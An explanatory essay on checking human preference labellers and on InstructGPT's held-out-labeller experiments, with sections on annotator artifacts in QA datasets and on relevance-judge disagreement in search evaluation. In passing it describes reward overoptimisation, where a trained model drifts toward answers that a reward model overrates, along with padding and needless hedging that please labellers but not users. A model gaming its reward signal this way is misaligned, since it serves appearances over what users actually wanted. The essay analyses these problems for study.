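Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should rate the answers at all, a question he credits to John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers. Prompt writers know what they wanted, but they may reward a model for agreeing with them. Giving the two jobs to different people is awkward in longer conversations, because the writer can't continue until someone chooses an answer.

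Agreement with the developer is still a common entry test for labellers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 labellers had to match at least 80% of a set of reference labels before they could begin. At least three then compared each pair of research reports, and the majority decided which was better. To catch carelessness, *PrivacyAlign* (2026) required labellers to give written reasons, which a language model screened for vagueness. The researchers reviewed labellers who were flagged often. If they confirmed that a labeller's work was poor, they removed all of it.

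Continuous checking is harder, because two careful people can disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse a simple model in which a labeller takes care over a share η of comparisons and tosses a coin for the rest. They compare two ways of estimating η. An expert can label some of the same pairs, or the labeller can unknowingly label some pairs twice. The expected rates of agreement are:

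with an expert: 1/2 + cη/2

with oneself: 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2

The term c measures how strongly the labeller and the expert lean the same way, and δ allows for careful labellers who change their minds. If each would choose answer A 70% of the time on every pair, c is 0.16. A labeller who always takes care will then agree with the expert 58% of the time, and one who takes care over only 80% of pairs will agree 56.4% of the time. These rates are so close that an expert would need to check a great many pairs to tell the two labellers apart. If δ is 0.1, the same labellers will agree with their own earlier answers 95% and 86% of the time. On three of four real datasets, Liu and colleagues found that an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 comparisons per labeller, even under optimistic assumptions, and a company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling.

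Labellers may be less consistent than the example assumes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In the formula, 68% implies a δ of 0.64 if everyone took full care, and a lower δ if some choices were careless. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and participants could also choose "about the same". For close calls, repeating pairs could still work better than an expert's check, but it would take more repeats than the example suggests.

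Liu and colleagues also propose tying pay to the results of such checks. They find that a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus for passing a threshold. But a labeller could earn the full bonus by consistently following a bad rule, such as always picking the summary that copied from the post, as OpenAI suspected its labellers of doing in 2019.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent labellers also reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so they would not have cancelled out in a larger sample. A developer's choice of quality check can therefore affect what the model learns to treat as harmful.

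Some developers now help labellers guess what the user wanted. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a system that shows labellers each search query alongside reference notes and an analysis of the searcher's intent. The developers say they do this to base ratings on accurate information instead of intuition. But the model being trained writes the analysis, so if it misreads a query, labellers may adopt the misreading and reward answers that fit it.

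## InstructGPT's two tests on held-out labellers

The contractors who preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time had also helped to train InstructGPT, so it might have won partly by learning what those 40 or so people happened to like. Most comparisons had only one rating, so a contractor who always favoured bullet points could have led the reward model to score bullet points highly.

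Ouyang and colleagues ran two experiments to see how far this had happened. In one, newly hired labellers compared the finished models. In the other, they trained reward models on some labellers' choices and measured how well those reward models predicted other labellers' choices.

### New labellers compare the models

The new labellers came from Scale AI and Upwork, like the training labellers, and used the same interface, but they had produced none of the training data. The researchers also hired them without the screening test, which had favoured candidates who agreed with the researchers. Any preference the new labellers showed for InstructGPT therefore couldn't have come from that screening.

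Both groups of labellers compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model trained on labellers' example answers but not their rankings. They did this for prompts written for InstructGPT and for prompts written for GPT-3, all from customers whose requests the models had not trained on.

Ouyang and colleagues chart the held-out labellers' win rates but do not print the values. They write that these labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 "at about the same rate" as the training labellers did, and that every size of InstructGPT still greatly outperformed GPT-3. The win rates they do print, such as 85% against GPT-3 and 73.4% (±2 points) against the supervised model, come from the training labellers.

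Two groups can report the same win rate without agreeing about individual prompts. If each group prefers InstructGPT's answer on 85 of 100 prompts, they may still disagree on as many as 30, because the 15 on which one group prefers GPT-3 may all be different from the other group's 15. A more direct check would be to have one labeller from each group rate the same pairs of answers and count how often the two labellers agree. OpenAI compared researchers with labellers this way in 2019 and found that the labellers seemed to have a standard of their own.

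The InstructGPT researchers report agreement only within each group. Held-out labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points) and training labellers 72.6% (±1.5). If both groups applied the same standard with some random error, a held-out labeller and a training labeller should have agreed about 75% of the time. A much lower rate between the groups would have suggested that they wanted different things, even if their win rates matched.

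Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more. The 4.7-point gap is too large to put down to chance, since its margin of error is about 2 points if the two figures are independent. Screening may have been unnecessary for consistent ratings. The two groups may also have rated different material. Held-out labellers only evaluated models, and some of their comparisons involved GPT-3, whose failures were often obvious. Training labellers also ranked answers from similar supervised models, which are harder to tell apart. Agreement between OpenAI's researchers on summaries had varied by about 15 points with the difficulty of the pair, so a modest change in the mix of comparisons could explain the whole gap. Agreement would also rise if the new labellers relied on the same shortcut.

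GPT-3's weakness also makes the main result less informative. In one example, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began a story about the frog. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference, but anyone who reads French would probably prefer InstructGPT's answer. When only one answer attempts the task, a labeller's taste in length or tone hardly matters, so new labellers will prefer InstructGPT even if it has learned some of the original labellers' tastes.

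Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model is a more sensitive test than comparing it with GPT-3, because the supervised model also follows instructions. But the test can miss tastes that InstructGPT picked up from the contractors, because the supervised model learned from example answers by the same group and may share some of those tastes. If both models write in the cheerful tone that those contractors used, a held-out labeller who dislikes cheerfulness will have no reason to mark down one more than the other. The comparison with GPT-3 would reflect that dislike, but combined with the much larger difference in ability.

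### Reward models predict other labellers' choices

In the second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues quantified the effect. They divided the training labellers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on data from four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They ran the whole procedure from three random starting points.

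Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the labeller preferred. It was 72.4% (±0.4 points) for labellers in the groups the reward model had trained on and 69.6% (±0.9) for labellers in the held-out group.

The appendix swaps the labels on these figures. It gives 72.4% as the accuracy between groups and 69.6% as the accuracy within them, which would mean that the reward models predicted held-out labellers better than the labellers they were trained on. The main text is almost certainly right, because it describes a small decrease for the held-out group, as one would expect. The margins of error also fit the main text, because each reward model could be tested on four groups it had trained on and only one it had not, and four times as much data should roughly halve the margin. Ouyang and colleagues kept only the first experiment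 in the main text of the conference version, so its readers find the second in the supplement, with the labels reversed.

A difference in the amount of training data can't have caused the drop, because both figures come from the same reward models. A group with unusually erratic labellers can't explain it either, because each group was left out in turn, so such a group would have lowered both averages.

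Guessing would be right half the time, so the reward models beat chance by 22.4 points on familiar labellers and 19.6 points on unfamiliar ones. The 2.8-point drop is one-eighth of their advantage over chance on familiar labellers. Allowing for both margins of error, the drop is probably between 1.8 and 3.8 points, or between 8% and 17% of that advantage. So the reward models learned something specific to their own labellers, but most of what they learned applied to the others.

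The 2.8-point drop is what would result if the left-out group judged exactly like the rest but preferred the opposite answer on about one pair in sixteen. This assumes that the reward models were equally accurate on all kinds of pairs.

This experiment used a narrower range of people than the first. The labellers in all five groups had passed the screening test and worked under the researchers' guidance. The appendix concludes only that reward models generalise to labellers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers". Any preference the researchers had passed on to all 40 contractors would raise the reward model's accuracy on the left-out group too.

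It also tested reward models, not InstructGPT itself. Most of the comparisons came from supervised models, whereas reinforcement learning pushes InstructGPT towards whatever answers score highest, including unusual ones that the reward model overrates. OpenAI had seen this with summaries, whose scores kept rising after labellers began to dislike them. A reward model that loses only 2.8 points on ordinary answers could therefore still train a language model that new labellers disliked. The first experiment covers this possibility because its held-out labellers rated the finished model.

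### How accurate could a reward model be?

Labellers disagree, so no reward model could reach 100% accuracy, and 72.4% is closer to the best possible score than it may look. When labellers split 70/30 on a pair, the reward model can match at most 70% of them. The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach against single ratings.

The labellers' agreement rate gives a rough idea of where the ceiling lies. Suppose that for every pair there is one answer that labellers generally favour, the shared choice, and that each labeller independently reports it with probability p. Two labellers agree if they both report the shared choice, which has probability p², or if they both depart from it, which has probability (1 − p)². So:

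agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 0.726 gives a p of about 0.84. Under these assumptions, a predictor that always picked the shared choice would match a single labeller about 84% of the time, and no predictor could do better.

The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because either of two labellers may depart from the shared choice, while a perfect predictor never does. The reward models could therefore still improve, even though their 72.4% almost equals the labellers' 72.6% and they predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller would have. On the same assumptions, the reward models picked the shared choice about 83% of the time for familiar labellers and 79% for unfamiliar ones. The gap widens from 2.8 points to about 4 because random errors in the ratings had been hiding part of it.

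The weakest assumption is that p is the same for every pair. Some comparisons are easy, such as the one about the time-travelling frog, and others are close to a coin toss. An agreement rate of 72.6% can arise from very different mixtures of easy and hard comparisons, each with its own ceiling. The last two columns of the table show how much of the possible improvement over chance the reward models achieved.

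| Mixture of pairs | Agreement ceiling | Achieved on familiar labellers | Achieved on left-out labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally hard | 84% | 67% | 58% |
| About 35% unanimous, the rest split 70/30 | 80% | 74% | 64% |
| About 45% unanimous, the rest coin tosses | 73% | 99% | 87% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. To see why, let d be 2p − 1 for each pair, so that d is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a unanimous choice. The agreement rate is then (1 + the average of d²)/2, and the ceiling is (1 + the average of d)/2. An agreement rate of 72.6% means the average of d² is 0.452. The average of d can't be lower than that, because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. It also can't be higher than the square root of 0.452, which is 0.672, and it reaches that value only when all pairs are equally hard. The ceiling therefore lies between 72.6% and 84%.

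Newer data confirm that pairs differ in difficulty. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public collections of preference ratings in which several people rated each comparison. It reports the share of people who chose each answer, and the spread of those shares differs between collections. The paper also trains reward models that output an average score and a measure of uncertainty for each answer. Together, these could in principle separate a pair that everyone finds mediocre from one that divides people.

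Researchers can estimate the ceiling directly when they have several ratings per pair, but the result depends on the method. *TASTE* (2026), a collection of preferences about AI-generated graphic design, uses five raters per pair and reports two ceilings for predicting the panel's majority vote. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of votes that matched the majority. The second, 76.7%, assumes that a predictor is always right on pairs with a clear majority and guesses on pairs where the panel was split, which implies that nearly half the pairs were split.

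The 74.1% needs careful interpretation because each rater's vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. Five people tossing coins would score about 69% by the same formula. The advice in *TASTE* is still sound. It recommends that developers report accuracy alongside the ceilings, and separately for clear and split pairs, because an overall figure alone is misleading. Ouyang and colleagues had too few repeated ratings to do this for most of their data. They acknowledged that labelling examples several times could have helped them find cases where their contractors disagreed.

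The formula also leaves out ties, which the researchers dropped before training the reward models. If they treated ties differently when measuring agreement, the 72.6% and 72.4% figures come from slightly different sets of comparisons.

Independence is the assumption that matters most for user intent. If labellers all misread a prompt in the same way, their agreement rises, and the misreading counts as the shared choice in the formula. The ceiling is still a correct limit on how well anyone could predict labellers' choices, but it doesn't measure how well anyone could predict what the prompt writer wanted.

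### A preference that both groups of labellers share

An example shows why neither experiment could detect such a mistake. Suppose a new model and its opponent each answer the same 100 prompts. On 60, the new model's answer is better and everyone can tell. On the other 40, the new model's answer is longer. Training labellers and held-out labellers both prefer the longer answer because it looks more thorough, but the people who wrote the prompts prefer the shorter one because they have to read and use it.

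The new model has learned to give labellers what they like, so it wins 100% of comparisons judged by either the training labellers or the held-out labellers. It wins 60% of those judged by the prompt writers. A reward model that had learned the labellers' rule would be perfectly accurate on both groups of labellers, so the second experiment would show no drop. Labellers would agree with each other 100% of the time, and the ceiling on the reward model's accuracy would also be 100%.

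Real ratings are noisier. Suppose that each person, whether labeller or writer, reports their group's preferred answer 84% of the time. The new model then wins 84% of comparisons when either group of labellers judges, but only 57% when the writers do. Labellers agree with each other 73% of the time, whichever group they come from. These labeller figures are close to those that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT, and they would be the same even if the writers agreed with the labellers about everything. InstructGPT's real customers may have been much closer to the labellers than the writers in this example are, but labellers' ratings can't show whether they were.

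A developer in this position could also release the wrong model. For example, a rival model might give the same answers as the new model on the 60 easy prompts and the shorter answers on the other 40. The rival would serve the prompt writers better, but both groups of labellers would prefer the new model on all 40 of those prompts. Hiring more labellers of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

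Length is a plausible problem, since OpenAI's labellers had tended to prefer longer summaries. As a precaution, the researchers instructed labellers in InstructGPT's final evaluation that a helpful answer is not "overly long or rambling" and does not repeat information from the question. A labeller who follows that rule will mark down obvious padding, but will find it harder to recognise a well-written answer that is longer than the customer needed, since that depends on what the customer already knew.

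Instructions can also give training and held-out labellers the same preference. The researchers had told the training labellers to reward humility. If they told the held-out labellers to do the same, both groups would reward needless hedging that would annoy a customer who wanted a straight answer.

### What each kind of held-out test rules out

"Held-out" can refer to prompts, customers or labellers, and each kind of test rules out a different explanation for a high win rate. The table lists five tests, starting with those easiest for a developer to set up.

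| What is new in the test | What a continued high win rate rules out | Did OpenAI run it for InstructGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model does well only on requests it practised | Yes |
| Customers | The model has fitted the habits of the customers in its training data | Yes |
| Labellers from the same source | The model has fitted the quirks of the people who trained it | Yes, in both experiments |
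| Labellers from another population | The model has fitted tastes common among one supplier's workers | No |
| The prompt writers themselves | Outside labellers share a mistaken idea of what writers wanted | No |

OpenAI changed the first three together in the experiment with new labellers. This is better than changing them one at a time, because a model might do well when only the customers or only the labellers are new, but fail when both are.

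The fourth test differs from the third in how the developer recruits labellers. Contractors from Scale AI and Upwork have chosen the same kind of work for similar pay, so new recruits from those companies may well resemble the training labellers. Later researchers have collected ratings from much wider groups of people. A retired teacher in Chile may read a prompt differently from a young graduate in Manila, and it would be useful to know about the disagreement, but both are still guessing what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

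Writers may reward a model for agreeing with them, but only they know what they wanted, so the other four tests combined can't replace the last one.

### What OpenAI claimed, and the case for the tests

OpenAI's claims were mostly modest. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment with new labellers "preliminary" and conclude that InstructGPT isn't "simply overfitting" to its training labellers, meaning that it hasn't just learned their particular preferences. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement that InstructGPT had become the default model for its customers, says that the models "haven't solely overfit". Both phrases allow for some overfitting, and the drop of 2.8 points suggests that there was some.

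OpenAI says in the announcement that the mix of people who shaped the model does not guarantee that its behaviour matches the preferences of any broader group, and describes the two experiments as a way to investigate this. They address only a small part of the question, because the held-out labellers came from the same two companies. OpenAI acknowledges this by adding that it needed to do more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

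The second of those gaps would remain even with a much wider pool of labellers. An average win rate can be high even when opinion is evenly divided on a minority of prompts, and the average is a poor guide to what the model should do on those prompts. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of text that mainly affects a minority group, where they think a developer may want to give more weight to labellers from that group. A held-out labeller picked at random from the same pool would usually belong to the majority and agree with its choice.

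Despite these limits, the tests showed whether people outside the training process would also prefer the model, a question OpenAI's summarisation papers had left open. A bad result was quite possible for InstructGPT, because the company had relied on a small team and mostly single ratings, and models trained on some question-answering datasets had already done worse on examples from annotators they hadn't learned from. If the reward models had learned only their own labellers' quirks, their accuracy on the left-out group would have fallen to about 50%, but they kept seven-eighths of their advantage over chance.

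Users share some of the preferences that labellers have in common. On tasks where an answer should draw only on text that the customer supplied, such as a summary, labellers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Labellers can check this against the text without knowing anything about the customer, and few customers would want a summary to include details that aren't in the document. So if two groups of labellers both prefer the answer without invented information, they are probably right about what the customer wanted.

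The agreement between the two groups of labellers could mean that both understood what customers wanted or that both misunderstood it in the same way. Disagreement would have been easier to interpret. If the held-out labellers had clearly preferred GPT-3's answers, at least one group would have been wrong about what customers wanted, and OpenAI would have known that its 85% figure depended on whom it had hired.

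## Question-answering datasets where models failed on new annotators

Three years before InstructGPT, Geva, Goldberg and Berant ran a similar test on question-answering data in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). When they trained models on examples from some people and tested them on examples from others, accuracy fell by as much as 23 points. OpenAI's reward models lost only 2.8 points in their five-group test.

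Geva and colleagues studied datasets that test language understanding. Researchers usually pay a small group of crowdworkers, called annotators, to write the examples. For a multiple-choice dataset, an annotator may write the question, the right answer and the wrong ones. If one annotator tends to make the right answer the longest, a model can get that person's questions right by picking the longest option. A test set written by the same people won't reveal the problem.

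### Three experiments with annotators' identities

BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, was tested on three datasets. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA both have multiple-choice questions. Annotators wrote the OpenBookQA questions from a given science fact, while the CommonsenseQA questions are about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, annotators read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model has to classify the pair as one of the three.

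They first added a code to each example that identified its annotator. The code contains no scientific or common-sense knowledge, so it can help only if different annotators leave different clues to the answer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but a difference that large would occur about one time in eight even if the codes were useless.

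A model doesn't need the code to identify an annotator if it can recognise their writing. In the second experiment, BERT classified each example as the work of one of the five most productive annotators or of someone else. The metric was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses an annotator's examples or attributes other people's examples to that annotator. On CommonsenseQA, the scores for the top five were between 0.76 and 0.91. BERT scored 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for every top annotator on MNLI.

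For the third experiment, Geva and colleagues re-split each dataset so that nobody wrote both training and test examples. In five splits, all the test examples came from one of the most productive annotators. In five others, they came from a group of five people who had each written few examples. The table shows how accuracy differed, in percentage points, from a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share written by top five | One top annotator held out | Five minor annotators held out |
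|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The 23-point drop comes from the smallest OpenBookQA test set, which has about 44 questions, or 0.8% of the data. The model got roughly ten more questions wrong than on a random split, and the standard deviation between runs was 7.8 points. The average drop across the five groups, about 17 points, is more reliable. All five groups showed a large drop, which is hard to explain by chance.

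The other columns are harder to interpret, because annotators also differ in how difficult their questions are. Accuracy can rise on a new annotator who writes easy questions, even if the model hasn't learned that person's habits. Geva and colleagues therefore moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a top annotator's examples into the training set, and removed other examples to keep its size constant. Accuracy on the rest of that annotator's questions rose by 10 to 20 points for all five top annotators in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, more than we would expect if the questions were simply hard. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

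CommonsenseQA models depended on having seen an annotator's work, although the re-splits alone barely showed it. Some of the gain may have come from subject matter rather than style, if an annotator wrote several questions on related topics. The researchers ran this check only for the top annotators, so difficulty could still explain part of the 23-point drop, for example if people who wrote few questions tended to write harder ones.

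Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was more robust because it is so large and its examples were spread more evenly among annotators. Five people wrote more than half of OpenBookQA, so a model trained on that dataset was trained mostly on their work. The number of examples per person can't explain the difference, since MNLI's annotators wrote over 1,000 each on average and OpenBookQA's about 65.

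They recommended that datasets use different annotators for training and test examples. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) introduced *StrategyQA*, a set of yes/no questions such as "Can human nails carve a statue out of quartz?" The dataset followed this advice, with 23 people writing the 2,290 training questions and six others writing the 490 test questions. With only six test writers, one person's unusually easy or hard questions can still shift the score.

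### Video questions without the video

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, found similar habits in TVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about clips from television shows. They gave a language model the questions and the five possible answers but not the clips. The model was right 49% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Common sense may explain some of the difference, but a model trained on TVQA did much worse on a similar dataset about films, so it had also learned patterns peculiar to TVQA.

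They then took TVQA's ten most productive annotators and held out each in turn, training the model on the other nine annotators' questions and testing it on the held-out annotator's. The model scored lower on nine of these ten splits than on a split where all ten annotators supplied both training and test questions. The drops ranged from 1.7 to 20.6 points and averaged about 12. On the remaining split, the model scored 23 points higher. The model never saw the video, so a lower score is better for the dataset because it means the model could guess fewer answers from the wording.

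These figures also mix unfamiliarity with difficulty, since each split tests one annotator and the comparison tests all ten. Yang and colleagues also trained models on single annotators, which helps to separate the two. The largest drop was for annotator w313, on whom the model scored 30%. A model trained on w313's own questions scored only 25% on new ones, so this person's wording offered few clues to the answers. The only annotator whose score rose was w118. The model trained on the other nine people got 74% of w118's questions right, but one trained only on w118 got 90%, so the first model had still missed some of w118's habits.

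Models may do worse on other people's questions when they are trained on questions from annotators who take shortcuts. For *Cascading Biases* (2022), Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar asked 73 annotators to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded their time and keystrokes. They looked for signs of shortcuts, such as working quickly, copying from the passage or always writing the right answer first. A model trained on questions from the third of annotators who scored highest on a combined measure of these signs got 83.4% of other people's questions right. Models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators averaged 86.9%. Six of the seven measures they tried showed a difference in the same direction, although the shortcut result for each came from a single training run.

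Here, randomly assigning each annotator to either training or test lowered accuracy by less than a point from the 87.5% reached when the same people could appear in both. The researchers had asked each annotator to write no more than 32 questions, so nobody could supply a quarter of the data, as one person had for OpenBookQA. The tasks and models also differed, but the result fits the idea that models are most likely to fail on new annotators when a few people write most of the dataset.

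### Writing examples and rating answers

OpenBookQA's annotators wrote the text that the model read, so it reflected their writing habits. A preference labeller usually writes neither the prompt nor the answers, and only chooses between the answers. A reward model therefore can't identify the labeller from the wording, whereas BERT could identify CommonsenseQA's annotators that way. The reward model learns a mix of its labellers' preferences, which may suit a new labeller from the same pool nearly as well as the original ones. This is probably one reason why OpenAI's reward models lost so little accuracy on labellers they hadn't been trained on.

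InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, so the warning about writers' habits applies directly to the answers and less directly to the rankings.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a close equivalent of Geva and colleagues' experiments, using ratings. They used 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, who had judged texts they hadn't written for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. They trained Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict each person's rating, using the same design as many reward models. Adding a code for the labeller clearly improved predictions on all five tasks when the model had already seen that person's ratings, but made almost no difference for new people, whose codes the model had never seen.

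People who only rate therefore also have habits that a model can learn if it is given the rater's identity. An ordinary reward model isn't given this, but it can still learn a habit that many of its labellers share, or one belonging to a labeller who supplied a large fraction of the ratings. The advice to test on new people and avoid relying on a few prolific ones also applies to preference data, but the size of the drop on OpenBookQA doesn't carry over.

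Splitting a dataset by annotator can't remove habits that annotators pick up from their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets and found that, on average, 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one pattern of wording, as did about 61% of the examples annotators then wrote. In one set of questions about how long events last, every example in the instructions used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions annotators wrote. When they collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the dominant pattern became much rarer. A new annotator who reads the same instructions will tend to copy the same pattern, just as a new labeller may pick up a preference for hedging from a developer's guidelines.

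The 2019 accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. BERT-base got only about half of OpenBookQA's questions right, and a model that knows the science has less to gain from learning an annotator's habits. Parmar and colleagues found some support for this. They trained two sizes of T5 only on examples that followed the pattern in the annotation instructions, then tested them on examples with and without that pattern. On the six datasets where they tested both sizes, the average gap was about 9 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. This suggests that the gap shrinks as models grow, but both models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how large it would be today.

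### Stable differences between annotators

The belief that annotators have lasting individual habits has held up better than the accuracy figures. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, treats such habits as established and cites Geva and colleagues among the evidence. It also reports an earlier finding that annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. An annotator's habits are therefore tendencies that a single rating may not show.

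Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, measured how many annotations it takes to identify an annotator. Four annotators had labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained each choice in writing. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the annotator after removing as much of the sentences' own content as they could. From one annotation (a label and its explanation), the classifier was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it averaged over 50 annotations, it was right 96.4% of the time.

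The explanations make this partly a test of writing style, so a developer who collects only choices would probably need more than 50 of them to recognise a labeller. But the labels also differed between annotators, with one choosing "neutral" more often than the others and another choosing "contradiction" most. Four people are too few to show how distinctive annotators would be in a large workforce.

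Demographic facts are a poor substitute for a person's past labels when predicting how they will label new items. Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education improved predictions mainly for people whose combination of the four was unique and therefore identified them, and didn't consistently help for people with common profiles. *Who and What?* (2026) likewise suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from how individuals react to particular items, and less from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Demographic effects do appear in some tasks, especially judgements of offensive language, but a developer can't assume that a new labeller will share the preferences of a training labeller of the same age and education.

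Training on a person's ratings doesn't guarantee that a model will predict that person well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 datasets. The methods did worse on people who often disagreed with others, while the number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference. Some of those people may have been hard to predict because they held unusual but consistent views, and others because they rated carelessly. In either case, a reward model's average accuracy can hide labellers whom it predicts badly, including some whose ratings it trained on.

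Averages can also hide disagreement between groups of labellers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that different pools of annotators disagreed substantially about individual items, even though they ranked the same six models in a stable order. The order held partly because the six models differed enough, so it might not hold for a longer list of similar models. Researchers can check for this disagreement only if they keep a record of who gave each rating, and that record had been discarded for two of the four collections that *Whose Gold?* examined.

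## Search engines: judges who wrote the query and judges who did not

Search researchers have argued since the 1950s about who should decide whether a result is good. Judges, also called assessors, decide which documents answer a query, much as labellers rate a chatbot's answers to a prompt. In some experiments the judges wrote the queries, so researchers could compare their judgements with those of people who hadn't written them. OpenAI didn't make this comparison for InstructGPT.

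### How judgements become a score

Researchers usually test search engines on a test collection. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes this as a set of documents, a set of queries (or topics) and a list of which documents are relevant to each query. Anyone can then use the list to score a new engine without going back to the judges. Many collections come from TREC, an annual evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in 1992. Nobody could read every document for every query, so TREC's judges read a pool of the top results, often the top 100, from the competing engines.

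TREC's early topics contained much more than a query. One, on the "Impact of foreign textile imports on U.S. textile industry", came with a paragraph explaining that the impact could be positive or negative and that the industry included dyeing, weaving and marketing. According to *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of NIST slides by Voorhees, the judges created the topics. They therefore knew what each query meant, although they had invented the need behind it for the test.

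Average precision is a common score. At each relevant document in the results, researchers calculate the share of results so far that are relevant, then average these shares. Suppose engine A puts document X first, Y third and Z tenth, while engine B puts Y second, X third and Z tenth. If all three are relevant, A scores (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/10) / 3, or 0.66. The table shows how the scores change when judges disagree about which documents are relevant.

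| Documents the judge calls relevant | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| X and Y | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Y and Z | 0.27 | 0.35 |

If a judge rejects Z, which both engines rank tenth, both scores rise and A stays ahead, but if a judge rejects X, A's top result, B moves ahead. Voorhees argues that the scores mean little on their own because they change with the judge, and that disagreement between judges matters only if it changes how engines compare.

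### Stable rankings from judges who disagree

In one of the earliest tests, in the early 1950s, two groups with rival library catalogues each judged which documents were relevant to 98 requests. They disagreed so much that the test failed, according to Saracevic's *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (2008). Saracevic lists four kinds of judge that researchers have used since: the person who asked the question, a subject specialist, an information professional, and "bystanders" such as students. Researchers least often use the person who asked the question, because those judgements are the hardest to get.

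In 1968, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton compared judgements by the writers of 48 queries with those of subject experts. Sanderson reports that agreement was low, but that three versions of a search engine ranked in the same order whichever judgements the researchers used. Most of the disagreement concerned documents far down the results, like Z in the example, which have little effect on most scores.

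Three versions of one engine is a small sample. Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, complained that the effects of disagreement were still "almost completely unstudied". NIST then ran a larger test, which Voorhees (2000) described in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. For one TREC collection, two more judges reassessed a sample of the documents for each topic, up to 200 that the topic's writer had called relevant and 200 that the writer had not. With three judges for each of 48 topics, Voorhees could rank the engines using one judge per topic, then repeat this with many other combinations of judges.

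Researchers often measure agreement between judges by overlap, the number of documents that every judge calls relevant divided by the number that at least one does. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists the overlap in Voorhees's study as 0.36. If two judges each call 100 documents relevant, an overlap of 0.36 means they have only about 53 in common.

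The rankings of engines were much more alike. Kendall's tau, the usual measure, is the share of pairs of engines that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if half the pairs are reversed. A NIST slide, TREC's *Consistency*, gives a mean tau of 0.938, so about 3% of pairs were reversed. Parry and colleagues list 0.89 for Voorhees's study, or between 5% and 6% of pairs. The slide also reports similar results for other queries, measures and types of judge.

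### When disagreement cancels out

Judges can disagree on individual queries and still rank the engines the same way, because an engine's score is an average over many queries. Suppose that engine A leads engine B by 0.05 on average when the query writers judge the results, and that switching to other judges changes the gap on each query by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over n queries, the average change has a standard deviation of 0.2/√n, which is about 0.028 for 50 queries. The new judges will still put A ahead about 96% of the time. If A's lead is only 0.01, that falls to about 64%.

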